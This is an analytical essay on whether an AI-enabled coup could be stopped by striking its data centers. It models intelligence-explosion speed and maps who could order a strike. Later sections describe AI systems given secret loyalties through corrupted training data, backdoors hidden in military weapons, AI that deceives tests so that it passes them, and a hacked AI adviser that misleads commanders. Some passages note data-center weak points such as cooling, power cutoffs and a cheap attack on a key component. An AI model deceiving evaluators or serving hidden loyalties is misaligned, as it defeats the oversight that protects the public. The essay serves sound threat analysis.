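# Whether an AI-enabled seizure of power would be decided before its data centers could be struck

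## The question and how to time it

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group relies on advanced AI to seize state power illegitimately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, explains why this might become possible. Even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. AI systems able to do the same work might take orders from one person without ever refusing. The paper concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, far beyond anything available when it was published.

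Such systems would run on physical machines in known places, and some people take comfort from that. Their argument has three steps:

1. The group needs its AI, both to take power and to keep it.
2. The AI needs data centers, the buildings that house the chips it runs on.
3. Data centers are large, fixed and easy to damage, so somebody can hit them.

If all three hold, a few missiles or someone turning off the right switch could end the coup. Compute is the usual word for AI chips together with the data centers and power that run them. A strike is any forcible act that stops the compute, whether by bombing, sabotage or cutting the power.

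One reply is that the seizure may be over before anyone has noticed it, decided what to do and acted. The other is that the group may soon command the forces that could have carried out the strike.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that action against data centers could come too late, though it is about a treaty violation rather than a coup. Plan A is a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a treaty under which the United States and China pause improvements to AI software but keep building compute. If either country cheated, the other could destroy or switch off its data centers, which the proposal calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Forethought fears that a cheating country would use all its hardware for an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI, and might finish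 within days or weeks. The other country could then be too late if it took several days to detect the breach, decide how to respond or reach the targets. The argument applies only partly to coups, because the cheater is a whole country and the speed depends on a stock of compute that nobody has yet.

### What a frontier data center is

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, and the frontier ones are the largest. One example is Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that OpenAI uses. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the site held the equivalent of about a million H100s at the start of November 2026. The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for measuring computing power. The site's computers can draw 824 megawatts, and it cost about $31 billion. Epoch AI, a research institute, works out such figures from satellite pictures,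 permits and company statements.

For someone planning a strike, how densely a data center's hardware is packed matters more than how much land the site covers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard cabinet, a little over two meters tall, that holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough to power 100 American homes and about ten times what a cabinet in an ordinary data center uses. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it to rows of cooling machines beside the building. Those machines have to stand in the open air, where satellites can photograph them, so the location of a big site is hard to keep secret. However, Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the compute.

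If the coolant stops, the computing stops almost at once. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* says that shutdown follows loss of flow within seconds, and that for a high-power chip it may take less than one. Vertiv sells such protection, so its estimate should be discounted somewhat. Uptime Institute (2025) makes the milder claim that liquid cooling can shorten the time machines keep running on battery power, and that one cooling fault can affect several machines. In early 2026, winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling at Abilene and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*.

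Electricity is the other weak point. Most data centers have diesel generators and batteries for when the grid fails, but some of the newest don't. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a site near Atlanta where the company left out on-site generation and battery backup for its AI chips, because the local grid is reliable and leaving them out saved money and time. Cutting the site's grid power would therefore shut down those chips.

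A chip that shuts down to protect itself can start again when the coolant returns, so an interruption to cooling may stop it for only hours or days. Destroying a component that is hard to replace causes a much longer outage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a tour of a data center with former special forces operators. One operator thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security guessed that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris value the facility at $2 billion and say many critical components are on back-order for years. These are off-the-cuff estimates about one site, and the report is too heavily redacted for outsiders to check them. Harris and Harris also say that simple, cheap additions would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack, and a group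 preparing a coup would have every reason to install them.

The number of sites may be a bigger obstacle to a striker than how well each one can withstand an attack. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 large AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computers. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 8 percent of that. Microsoft has linked its Atlanta site to another in Wisconsin and to older supercomputers through a dedicated network, so it can move work among them. Losing one building would reduce such a system's capacity but might not stop it. But no company head controls all 99 sites, and the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

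### Ways to stop one

Bombing is the crudest method, and it has already been used. In 2026 Iranian missiles and drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* presents the strikes as a sign of things to come.

Cutting a data center's power needs no explosives, and the equipment to do it is becoming standard in Texas. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, a 2025 law, requires utilities to prepare a way to cut off large customers during a "firm load shed", when the grid is so short of power that its operator has to disconnect people. The rule covers most large customers that join the high-voltage network after 2025, and the utility must install any necessary switching gear before connecting them. Utility Dive lists data centers first among those affected. The legislators had grid emergencies in mind, and a utility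 that used the equipment against a coup would be on uncertain legal ground, but the equipment will already be in place. It would do less against a site with its own gas plant, and Epoch AI expected Abilene to start out with one.

Police can also enter a data center and seize the machines. In 2019 German police raided one that hosted criminal websites in a former NATO bunker, five floors deep and behind iron doors. Data Center Dynamics reports that the raid followed a long investigation and involved more than 600 officers, who seized roughly 200 servers. None of the suspects was in the building, and police arrested several at a local restaurant. Seizing the machines would be harder if the group expected a raid and had armed guards or armed robots.

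Remote shutdown is, in theory, the fastest method. Under Plan A, American chips would run only as long as they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. This is a design for a future treaty, and Forethought points out that a party breaking the treaty could secretly disable the mechanism beforehand, then fly in troops to defend the data centers against cruder methods of shutting them down.

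### Who would seize power, and who would strike

Forethought considers three kinds of people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup: leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state, and military officials. Those who might strike the data centers are the forces and agencies of the plotters' own state, units that mutiny against leaders they consider illegitimate, and foreign states. Which of them could still strike depends largely on who is seizing power.

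The head of an AI company starts with computers but no army. The state could use any method against them, from a police raid to an air strike, and the less violent methods would probably be enough. It would need foreign help only if the company head first acquired armed force, which Forethought thinks could happen, for example, through hacked or secretly built weapons.

For a head of state the position is nearly the reverse. In a self-coup, where someone who already heads the government seizes powers the law does not give, the police and the air force take orders from the person they would need to stop. That leaves mutineers and foreigners. A foreign government would have to attack another country's territory, and the Modern War Institute authors expect location inside the United States or China to protect data centers from all but the most aggressive attacks. (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,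 a proposal of March 2025, would have states threaten sabotage of this kind in advance.)

A general is somewhere in between, commanding some forces but needing to keep the others in barracks. Forethought observes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest of the military from intervening.

### The timing condition

The reply about speed comes down to comparing two stretches of time.

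The striker faces three delays. Detection delay runs from the start of the dangerous activity until someone able to respond notices it. Decision delay runs from then until an order goes out. Execution time runs from the order until the compute has stopped. If the group running the compute has several sites, execution lasts until every site it needs has stopped.

On the group's side there is the preparation phase, in which it builds its means of seizing power, openly or in secret, and then the overt phase, from the first unmistakable move to secure control. A strike comes in time if

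*detection delay + decision delay + execution time < remaining preparation phase + overt phase*

where "remaining" means whatever is left of the preparation phase when the clock starts. The numbers below are illustrative. They are not estimates of how long anything would take.

| Illustrative case | Detection (days) | Decision (days) | Execution (days) | Total | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
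| Visible preparation | 40 | 10 | 1 | 51 | 63 |
| Hidden preparation | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Visible but ambiguous preparation | 40 | 23 | 1 | 64 | 63 |

Suppose the group prepares for 60 days in plain view and then needs 3 days to take over. Someone notices on day 40, takes 10 days to decide and 1 day to strike. The strike is finished on day 51, 12 days before the takeover would be complete.

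Now suppose the preparation is hidden, so that the clock starts at the overt move and only the 3 days of the takeover are left. Half a day to detect, three days to decide and half a day to strike make four days. The strike is a day late, although everyone involved moved much faster than before. (Counting from the start of the hidden preparation gives the same answer, 64 days against 63.)

The ambiguous case seems the most realistic, because much of the preparation for an AI-enabled coup would look like ordinary business, such as a company buying chips or an army buying drones. Observers notice on day 40 but cannot agree on what they are seeing, so they put off deciding whether to strike until the overt move on day 60 makes the situation clear. They then need three more days to decide and one to strike, so detecting the preparation early gains them nothing.

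The claim that a seizure could be over within days is weaker on its own than it sounds. In the visible case, the strike on day 51 would come before the takeover even if the takeover lasted only an hour. The claim supports the conclusion that a strike would come too late only if the preparation would also be hidden or misread by the people watching. Where that is true, the delay to shorten is the time taken to decide on a strike. In the hidden case, that time would have to fall below two days, which probably requires pre-delegation, where leaders grant authority to use force in advance.

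A strike that satisfies the inequality can still fail unless two further conditions hold. First, the striking forces must still obey someone outside the group. If the group's people take over the air force on day 45, an order to strike on day 50 won't be carried out. Second, losing the compute must still reverse the outcome. By day 51 the group might have copied its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, to machines elsewhere. Forethought expects a treaty-breaker to do this just before its data centers are destroyed. Or the group might hold the capital with human soldiers who no longer need the AI's help. The window of vulnerability is the period in which a strike would still work and someone willing to order it still controls the forces, and it can close well before day 63.

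The answer also depends largely on what "secure" means. A ruler in the presidential palace has not secured control if the police are AI systems that all run in a handful of data centers and a foreign air force can still strike those buildings.

Nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup. Forethought's 2026 paper *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* still treats one as something that careless government use of AI could ultimately lead to. Every interval in the inequality therefore has to be estimated from related evidence. Models of AI progress bear on how short the preparation phase could be, and the history of ordinary coups bears on the overt phase. Incidents at AI companies give some idea of detection delay and of how long a shutdown takes once somebody wants one. Past decisions to use force bear on decision delay, while the Gulf strikes and a strike simulation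 bear on execution time. Scenario analyses address who would command the forces, and deterrence theory addresses whether foreign rivals would notice in time and dare to act. The overt phase has the most evidence, since Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but there is no such record for an AI-driven preparation phase.

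## Models of how fast an AI lead could become decisive

People who fear that an AI-enabled coup could be over in days usually reason that an intelligence explosion might finish within days or weeks, so whoever ran it would have overwhelming power by the end of the month. This argument combines two separate intervals. The first is the time AI takes to go from doing AI research without human help to being vastly superhuman. The second is the time it then takes before a group can use that AI to defeat armed people who are trying to stop it.

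A strike on the data centers is more likely to work before the group has turned its AI lead into military power. During an intelligence explosion, the group has little besides software and chips, so cutting the power would stop the group, at least until someone starts a copy of the model elsewhere. A group that has already used its AI to build weapons, or to take control of someone else's weapons, might still win after losing its data centers.

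The intervals can overlap. The AI in Forethought's coup paper only has to outperform the best human experts, so it could arrive well before vastly superhuman AI. But nearly all the modeling is of the intelligence explosion.

### How AI research could speed itself up

AI companies improve their models by using more chips and by improving the software (the algorithms, data and training recipes). Until recently, people did all the software research. If AI does this research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, which then improve the software further. A software intelligence explosion occurs if this loop keeps getting faster without any new chips.

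Improvements get harder to find, which works against the feedback loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. Software has probably improved faster. If that continues, the loop will more than offset the diminishing returns, and the first AI able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better AI within months, without any more chips.

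A toy model shows how much depends on this comparison. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose also that research goes faster in proportion to software efficiency, because better software runs more researchers. Then each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Say the first doubling takes 30 days:

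- With *r* = 1.5, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take about 131 days, and the last one takes less than four.
- With *r* = 1, every doubling takes 30 days and the ten take 300.
- With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes a third longer than the last, and the ten take more than four years.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI researchers. The historical figure comes from human researchers, and headcount is a crude measure of how much research they did.

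The toy model also leaves out experiments. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI researchers also run on chips, so when the stock is fixed they compete with their own experiments for it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, models this with a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which research labor and experiment compute matter about equally. If the chips available for experiments stay the same, the speed of software progress then rises with the square root of labor. Making progress ten times as fast takes a hundred times the labor, and making it a hundred times as fast takes ten thousand times the labor.

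The formula may overestimate how fast progress could be. It assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments, though with diminishing returns, and that assumption may be wrong. A reader's comment on an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, gives the extreme case for coding, in which half the job is something other than coding and code can't replace any of it. Even infinitely fast coding would then at most double the output. Training time also limits progress, because a large training run takes weeks or months however clever its designers are, though they can get some improvement by adjusting existing models.

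### Published estimates of its length

Most published estimates run from months to a year or two. Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), start from guesses about three quantities: how much full automation speeds up research at first, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software is from its ultimate limits. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

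In the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before allowing for AI's own contribution to research, Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected slower growth in chips and staff to lengthen it. By July they had raised their preliminary figure for the pace to 75 percent.

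The project's model forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The model tracks "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as though they were extra chips, so its builders must guess how much of it an Automated Coder needs. They first based the guess on the length of coding tasks AI can handle, measured by the time a person would take. But nobody knows how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to handle, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies, and they have also tried using revenue.

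The forecasts have shifted substantially within months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Part of the change came from new data, and part came from Kokotajlo cutting the task length he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the whole team expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

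The time available for a strike depends on how long an intelligence explosion takes, not on when it starts. One that starts in 2027 could still take two years, and one that starts in 2040 could take a month.

### What a stockpile of chips would do

Estimates of days or weeks also require a very large stock of chips to be in place before better software arrives. Forethought did the calculations in July 2026 in its essay on Plan A, the proposed treaty between the United States and China.

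The calculation uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Under the treaty, the world's stock of AI chips would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, making it roughly 100 times larger by 2033, and would grow roughly another 100-fold by 2040.

A hundredfold is two tenfold steps, so the explosion goes 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year then lasts 365 ÷ 25, or about 15 days. Ten thousandfold is four steps, so the explosion goes 5⁴ = 625 times faster and lasts about 14 hours.

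The result is very sensitive to the factor of five, so the table varies that factor and keeps the one-year starting point. Only the last row uses the AI Futures Project's estimate.

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | Duration with 100 times the compute | Duration with 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 91 days | 23 days |
| 3 times | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |

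The one-year starting point is an assumption too. If the explosion would otherwise have taken three years, 100 times the compute would shorten it to 44 days.

Steps that extra chips can't shorten would be a bigger problem for the estimate. Suppose they take up a tenth of the original year, perhaps because some training stages have to happen in order or because researchers need the result of one experiment before designing the next. Those 36.5 days would remain, so even with 10,000 times the compute, the explosion would take about 37 days. A treaty-breaker could shorten the explosion, though, by immediately using all the software techniques that the treaty had banned and so starting from a better position.

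All of this describes a stockpile that a treaty would create in the 2030s. Companies now use new chips as they arrive and improve their software at the same time, so no country has a hundredfold backlog of hardware waiting for better algorithms. A coup plotter would also control only a share of the world's compute.

Forethought suggests that, with the stockpile in place, one secret project could have superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that no rival or coalition could stop the project from taking control. The arithmetic supports the one-week timeline, given its assumptions. But the project would gain that advantage only if it could also turn superintelligence into power quickly, and that claim needs a separate argument.

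### What METR found at Anthropic

The best measurement of the loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They called their estimate highly uncertain and said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

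The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's models improved on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

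A faster pace alone wouldn't show that the loop had started, since a company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, and researchers described only "signs of life".

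Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. The worst gap concerns bottlenecks, which will determine whether the loop keeps speeding up. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

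Still, the estimate is evidence against the view that the loop would be weak. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That puts this kind of acceleration five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

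Cotra thinks the doubling of overall progress is more impressive than it sounds, because software is only one source of progress and labor is only one input to software. If chip purchases don't speed up, software progress has to be perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Under the square-root rule, that takes four to nine times the research labor. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labor needed rises further after some months, and Cotra's rough guess is ten times. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. The same calculation counts against an explosion within days, since ten times the labor only doubles overall progress.

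### What a doubling implies about days and weeks

Taken at face value, METR's estimate of a doubled pace means two years of progress in one. An explosion lasting days would require a far greater speedup. Fitting ten years of progress at the old pace into two weeks, for example, would take about 260 times that pace.

But the pace may keep rising. Suppose that when an explosion starts, vastly superhuman AI is five years away at the old rate of progress, and that the pace starts at double that rate. The five years and the rules in the table are assumptions chosen for the example.

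| What happens after each old-style year of progress | Total time | Time taken by the last old-style year |
|---|---|---|
| The pace stays at double | 30 months | 6 months |
| The pace rises by a fifth | 21.5 months | 88 days |
| The pace doubles | 11.6 months | 11 days |

The whole process takes most of a year even in the bottom row, which resembles the naive extrapolation that Cotra says would bring superintelligence within a year. Progress on a scale of days comes only at the end. An observer would have eleven months to act if they noticed the acceleration when it began, but only eleven days if they didn't notice it until the final stage. METR did see the pace double, but Anthropic had invited it in, which a company head planning a coup would be very unlikely to do.

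A fast explosion also makes a small lead more valuable. If a company three months ahead of its rival starts progressing 25 times faster, and the rival doesn't, those three months give it more than six years of progress at the old pace. The lead grows this much only if the rival can't copy the company's advances. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a 2026 analysis of whether AI could make a disarming nuclear attack possible, suggests that leading companies have stayed close together mainly because researchers change employers and take secrets with them. Stricter secrecy could stop these leaks.

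### How likely a fast explosion is

Some well-informed people doubt that the loop will cause runaway progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of a software-only explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent. By this he meant about ten years of progress in six months, with a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed real-world data. He thought there was too little evidence for high confidence, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of such an explosion above 50 percent and thought full automation of AI research in 2027 was slightly more likely than not.

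The two rightly agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge. A 15 percent chance of something this dangerous would justify a great deal of preparation. The event Erdil doubts would take about six months, so the disagreement doesn't depend on an explosion lasting days.

Patel has moved toward Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two months earlier, Naam made the skeptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). METR's estimate weakens the claim that nothing unusual is happening, but a company can run at double pace for years without an intelligence explosion.

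Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it may automate AI research. But they doubt that its capabilities will determine how quickly it has effects, because people and organizations have to change before a new capability does much, and they change slowly. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its results on open-ended ones.

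The gap between well-specified and open-ended tasks matters for METR's estimate, which covers well-specified ones. Seizing a government is among the most open-ended tasks, because nobody can practice it thousands of times against an automatic grader and the opponents adapt.

The argument that organizations are slow to adapt to AI applies less to a coup. A hospital system or a ministry might take ten years to reorganize around AI, but a small group needs only to reorganize itself. A group that depends on a large institution, such as an army that must trust AI with its weapons, still has to wait for that institution to change.

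### From capability to usable power

Turning an AI's capability (something it can do when asked) into usable power (an effect on opponents who resist) may require factories, tests under realistic conditions, access to the opponents' systems, and people or machines to carry out the plan.

Hacking is the quickest route because the targets already exist and the attacker needs no new factory, perhaps only a connection. One data center can run many copies of the AI, each working on a different target. Strategy is also quick to produce, and a good plan might make a small force much more effective. An AI could also persuade thousands of people at once, with a message written for each. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), lists superhuman strategy and negotiation among the main unknowns affecting whether AI could bring a decisive advantage.

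Some forecasts allow hardly any time between capability and power. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel as saying that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance, on the current path, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That forecast is about the AI's ability, so a group that wanted to use the AI would still have to act.

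Each of the quick routes depends on something the group doesn't control. The most important military systems may have no outside connection for a hacker to use, or their operators may go back to radios and paper. A plan needs forces to carry it out. People take time to be persuaded, and some of them will report the approach.

Weapons take longer because somebody has to make the parts, assemble them, find out why the first batch fails and make another. AI can shorten the design work, but if design is half of a two-year project, the rest still takes a year even if design is instant. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an early case for a fast intelligence explosion, argues that no known bottleneck would definitively slow AI research, but it expects dramatic leaps in robotics and other fields of science and technology "within years".

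Of the capabilities with published time estimates, a nuclear counterforce strike is the hardest to achieve and is expected to take the longest to develop. In such a strike, one state destroys nearly all of another's nuclear weapons before they can be launched. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a country could become able to do this two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

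In the analysis's scenario, the attack comes without warning in peacetime, when most weapons are at known bases and only a handful of submarines are hidden at sea. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the target country's leaders would need more than fifteen to assess the situation and order a reply. The attacker would still have to find the submarines and shoot down any surviving missiles that were launched. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with about a 55 percent chance of success. The scenario includes thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space, affordable only because AI has cut the cost of designing and making them.

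The two-to-five-year range is a judgment, not the result of a calculation. It is also based on a mid-2030s scenario in which the leading AIs are not necessarily superintelligent, so a vastly superhuman AI might gain a decisive lead sooner. But according to the same analysis, experiments would eventually limit the pace however capable the AI is, because somebody must still run the tests and report the results. A defender with two years also has options, and the analysis lists attacks on data centers among them.

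Few coup plotters would need counterforce capabilities. Someone seizing one country has to defeat or neutralize only the forces inside it, and a head of state may already have a nuclear arsenal that deters foreign attack. Counterforce matters for a group that wants a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world, or that can keep its data centers only by disarming a nuclear power willing to bomb them.

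Pruet and colleagues give an example of how far science could run ahead of armed forces. Navies rely on submarines being hard to find. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. By then, before the last of the twelve new American Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment, the science would be about fifty years beyond where it would otherwise have been at the end of the class's planned service. This example only describes what scientists would know, and someone would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea.

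Armed forces also have to learn to use the technology they get. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. A plotter with AI-run robots might avoid much of this problem, because the robots would need less retraining than soldiers. But someone would have to build the robots first, and an army of them would be hard to hide.

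The fast routes to power tend to be the ones outsiders are least likely to notice. Factories and interceptor launches show up in satellite pictures over months or years, which gives anyone considering a strike time to act, if they understand what they are seeing. Hacking and persuasion require no visible construction, so a group that relied on them could move from a secret intelligence explosion to the overt phase with little for outsiders to see.

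Power won by hacking may also be the easiest to undo. If the AI has to keep fighting technicians for control of their systems, a strike that stops its compute gives them a chance to win, but it wouldn't change the mind of a general the AI had already persuaded.

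## Scenario analyses of who would command the forces able to strike

The second reply to people who are reassured by the vulnerability of data centers is that a group that succeeded in seizing power would soon command the forces that could have struck them. Whether this is true depends on who the group is and how it gains control of armed forces.

Most of the evidence comes from scenarios, which are stories written to work out how a seizure of power might go. They are useful for identifying the steps a plot would need. But the writer decides what everyone does, so a scenario in which the air force stays on the ground is weak evidence that a real air force would.

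### Who could order a strike at each stage

The table shows who could still order a strike if the attempt is going well for the group.

| Who is seizing power | When preparation starts | When the open move begins | Once the capital is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Foreign governments, or officers willing to mutiny | The same, plus a lawful successor if the legislature can still install one | Foreign governments, and mutineers if human crews remain |
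| Company head | The government | The government, if its leaders are alive and its weapons still obey them | Foreign governments, and military units that reject the new ruler |
| Military official | The government, and commanders outside the plot | The same, if they can still reach one another | Foreign governments, and commanders who have not accepted the result |

A head of state has lawful command of the military from the outset, so a domestic strike on the data centers would require officers to disobey. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup paper, told the podcast host Filan in *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that American military personnel are strongly opposed to breaking the law and loyal to the Constitution, which makes it very hard for a president to get their active help in a coup. But a president whose AI does the work may only need the air force not to act. Many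 officers who would refuse an unlawful order would probably not bomb a building in Texas against orders.

A legislature could in principle solve this problem by removing the president, so that pilots could attack on a successor's lawful orders. But in self-coups like Venezuela's, the ruler gradually fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists, as Davidson describes, which weakens the institutions that could transfer command. Civilians may keep the ability to stop a data center for longer. Technicians can shut it down and utility workers can cut its power, unless the president has already replaced them with AI.

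The government keeps all its options against the head of a company unless that person builds an army, gains hidden control of the state's weapons, or kills the people who would order a strike.

A military official attempting a coup has to keep other commanders' forces idle, and AI could help. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers with access to the most advanced hacking tools break into it and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The commanders who might have ordered a strike still have their aircraft and pilots, and a few phone calls telling them the truth might persuade them to oppose the coup. Bombing the adviser's data centers would help only in the first hours, because once the other commanders have accepted the new government, it no longer needs the AI to deceive them.

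These three kinds of seizer can also join forces. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company builds a superintelligence loyal to its senior people and to government officials, which gives them power over humanity's future. If that group includes the president, it controls the data centers and lawfully commands the air force from the start, which puts it in the same position as a head of state for the purpose of a strike.

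### Four routes to military control

Forethought describes four ways to gain control of enough military force for a coup without relying on human soldiers. Three of them work only if the armed forces already widely use autonomous AI robots and drones that can fully replace soldiers.

| Route | Needs wide military use of autonomous AI? | What outsiders could see beforehand | When a domestic strike stops being possible |
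|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Yes | The purchases, and probably a dispute over whose orders the AI obeys | Gradually, as AI replaces human crews |
| Secret loyalties | Yes | The purchases, but not the loyalties | Possibly long before anyone knows |
| Hacking | Yes | Little or nothing | Suddenly, when the hackers disable or seize the weapons |
| Secret build-out | No | Factories and robots, but perhaps not their purpose | When the new force can defeat or kill those who would order a strike |

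In a **flawed command structure**, the weapons openly obey one person too readily. In Forethought's example, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The head of state argues that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. All of this might be legal, and it could go on in full view for years without observers agreeing on what it meant.

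Forethought points out in a footnote that a head of state might be able to stop robots from intervening against a coup, even if the robots would refuse to storm a parliament. That power would be enough for a head of state to protect data centers from the country's own forces.

Forethought's remedies for a coup could also hinder a strike on data centers. Requiring several people to approve orders to any large group of autonomous weapons makes it harder for one person to misuse them, but it would also add to the decision delay if the government wanted to use them against plotters. A remote off switch that works without the AI's cooperation could let a loyal official stop a robot coup, but an official who sided with the plotters could use it to ground drones on their way to a data center.

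With **secret loyalties**, the weapons appear to obey the state but serve someone else, most likely the head of the company whose AI helped design them. The government would believe it could still strike until it gave the order and nothing happened. Testing the weapons when the military buys them might be too late, because the AI that designed them could already have been disloyal and worked hard to help them pass. Forethought judged in April 2025 that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed would be very difficult with the AI of the time, but expected it to become much easier once AI does the development work.

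AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a timeline for this route. In July 2027, the head of a fictional company called OpenBrain asks an unmonitored AI model whether it could make all the company's AI systems secretly loyal to him. In August he persuades a few submissive employees to give him the access he lacks, supposedly for an investigation into insider threats, and the AI corrupts the training data. The government soon takes over much of the company's decision-making and removes his special access, but too late, because the AI is already loyal to him and passes that loyalty on to its successor. In early 2028 the government hands the rival companies' compute to OpenBrain, and later that year the AI hides back doors in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons.

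The CEO could then probably carry out a military coup, but he rules through a weak president instead. Because he never takes power openly, there is no moment when the danger becomes unmistakable, which is a problem for anyone relying on a strike. The merger also makes stopping the AI more disruptive, since it would now mean shutting down the country's whole AI industry and not just one company's data centers.

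The best chance to stop him came in August 2027, when he still needed employees to hand over access and one of them could have reported him. The heads of rival companies later became suspicious and insisted on tests, but the AI passed them by deception and officials attributed their suspicions to envy.

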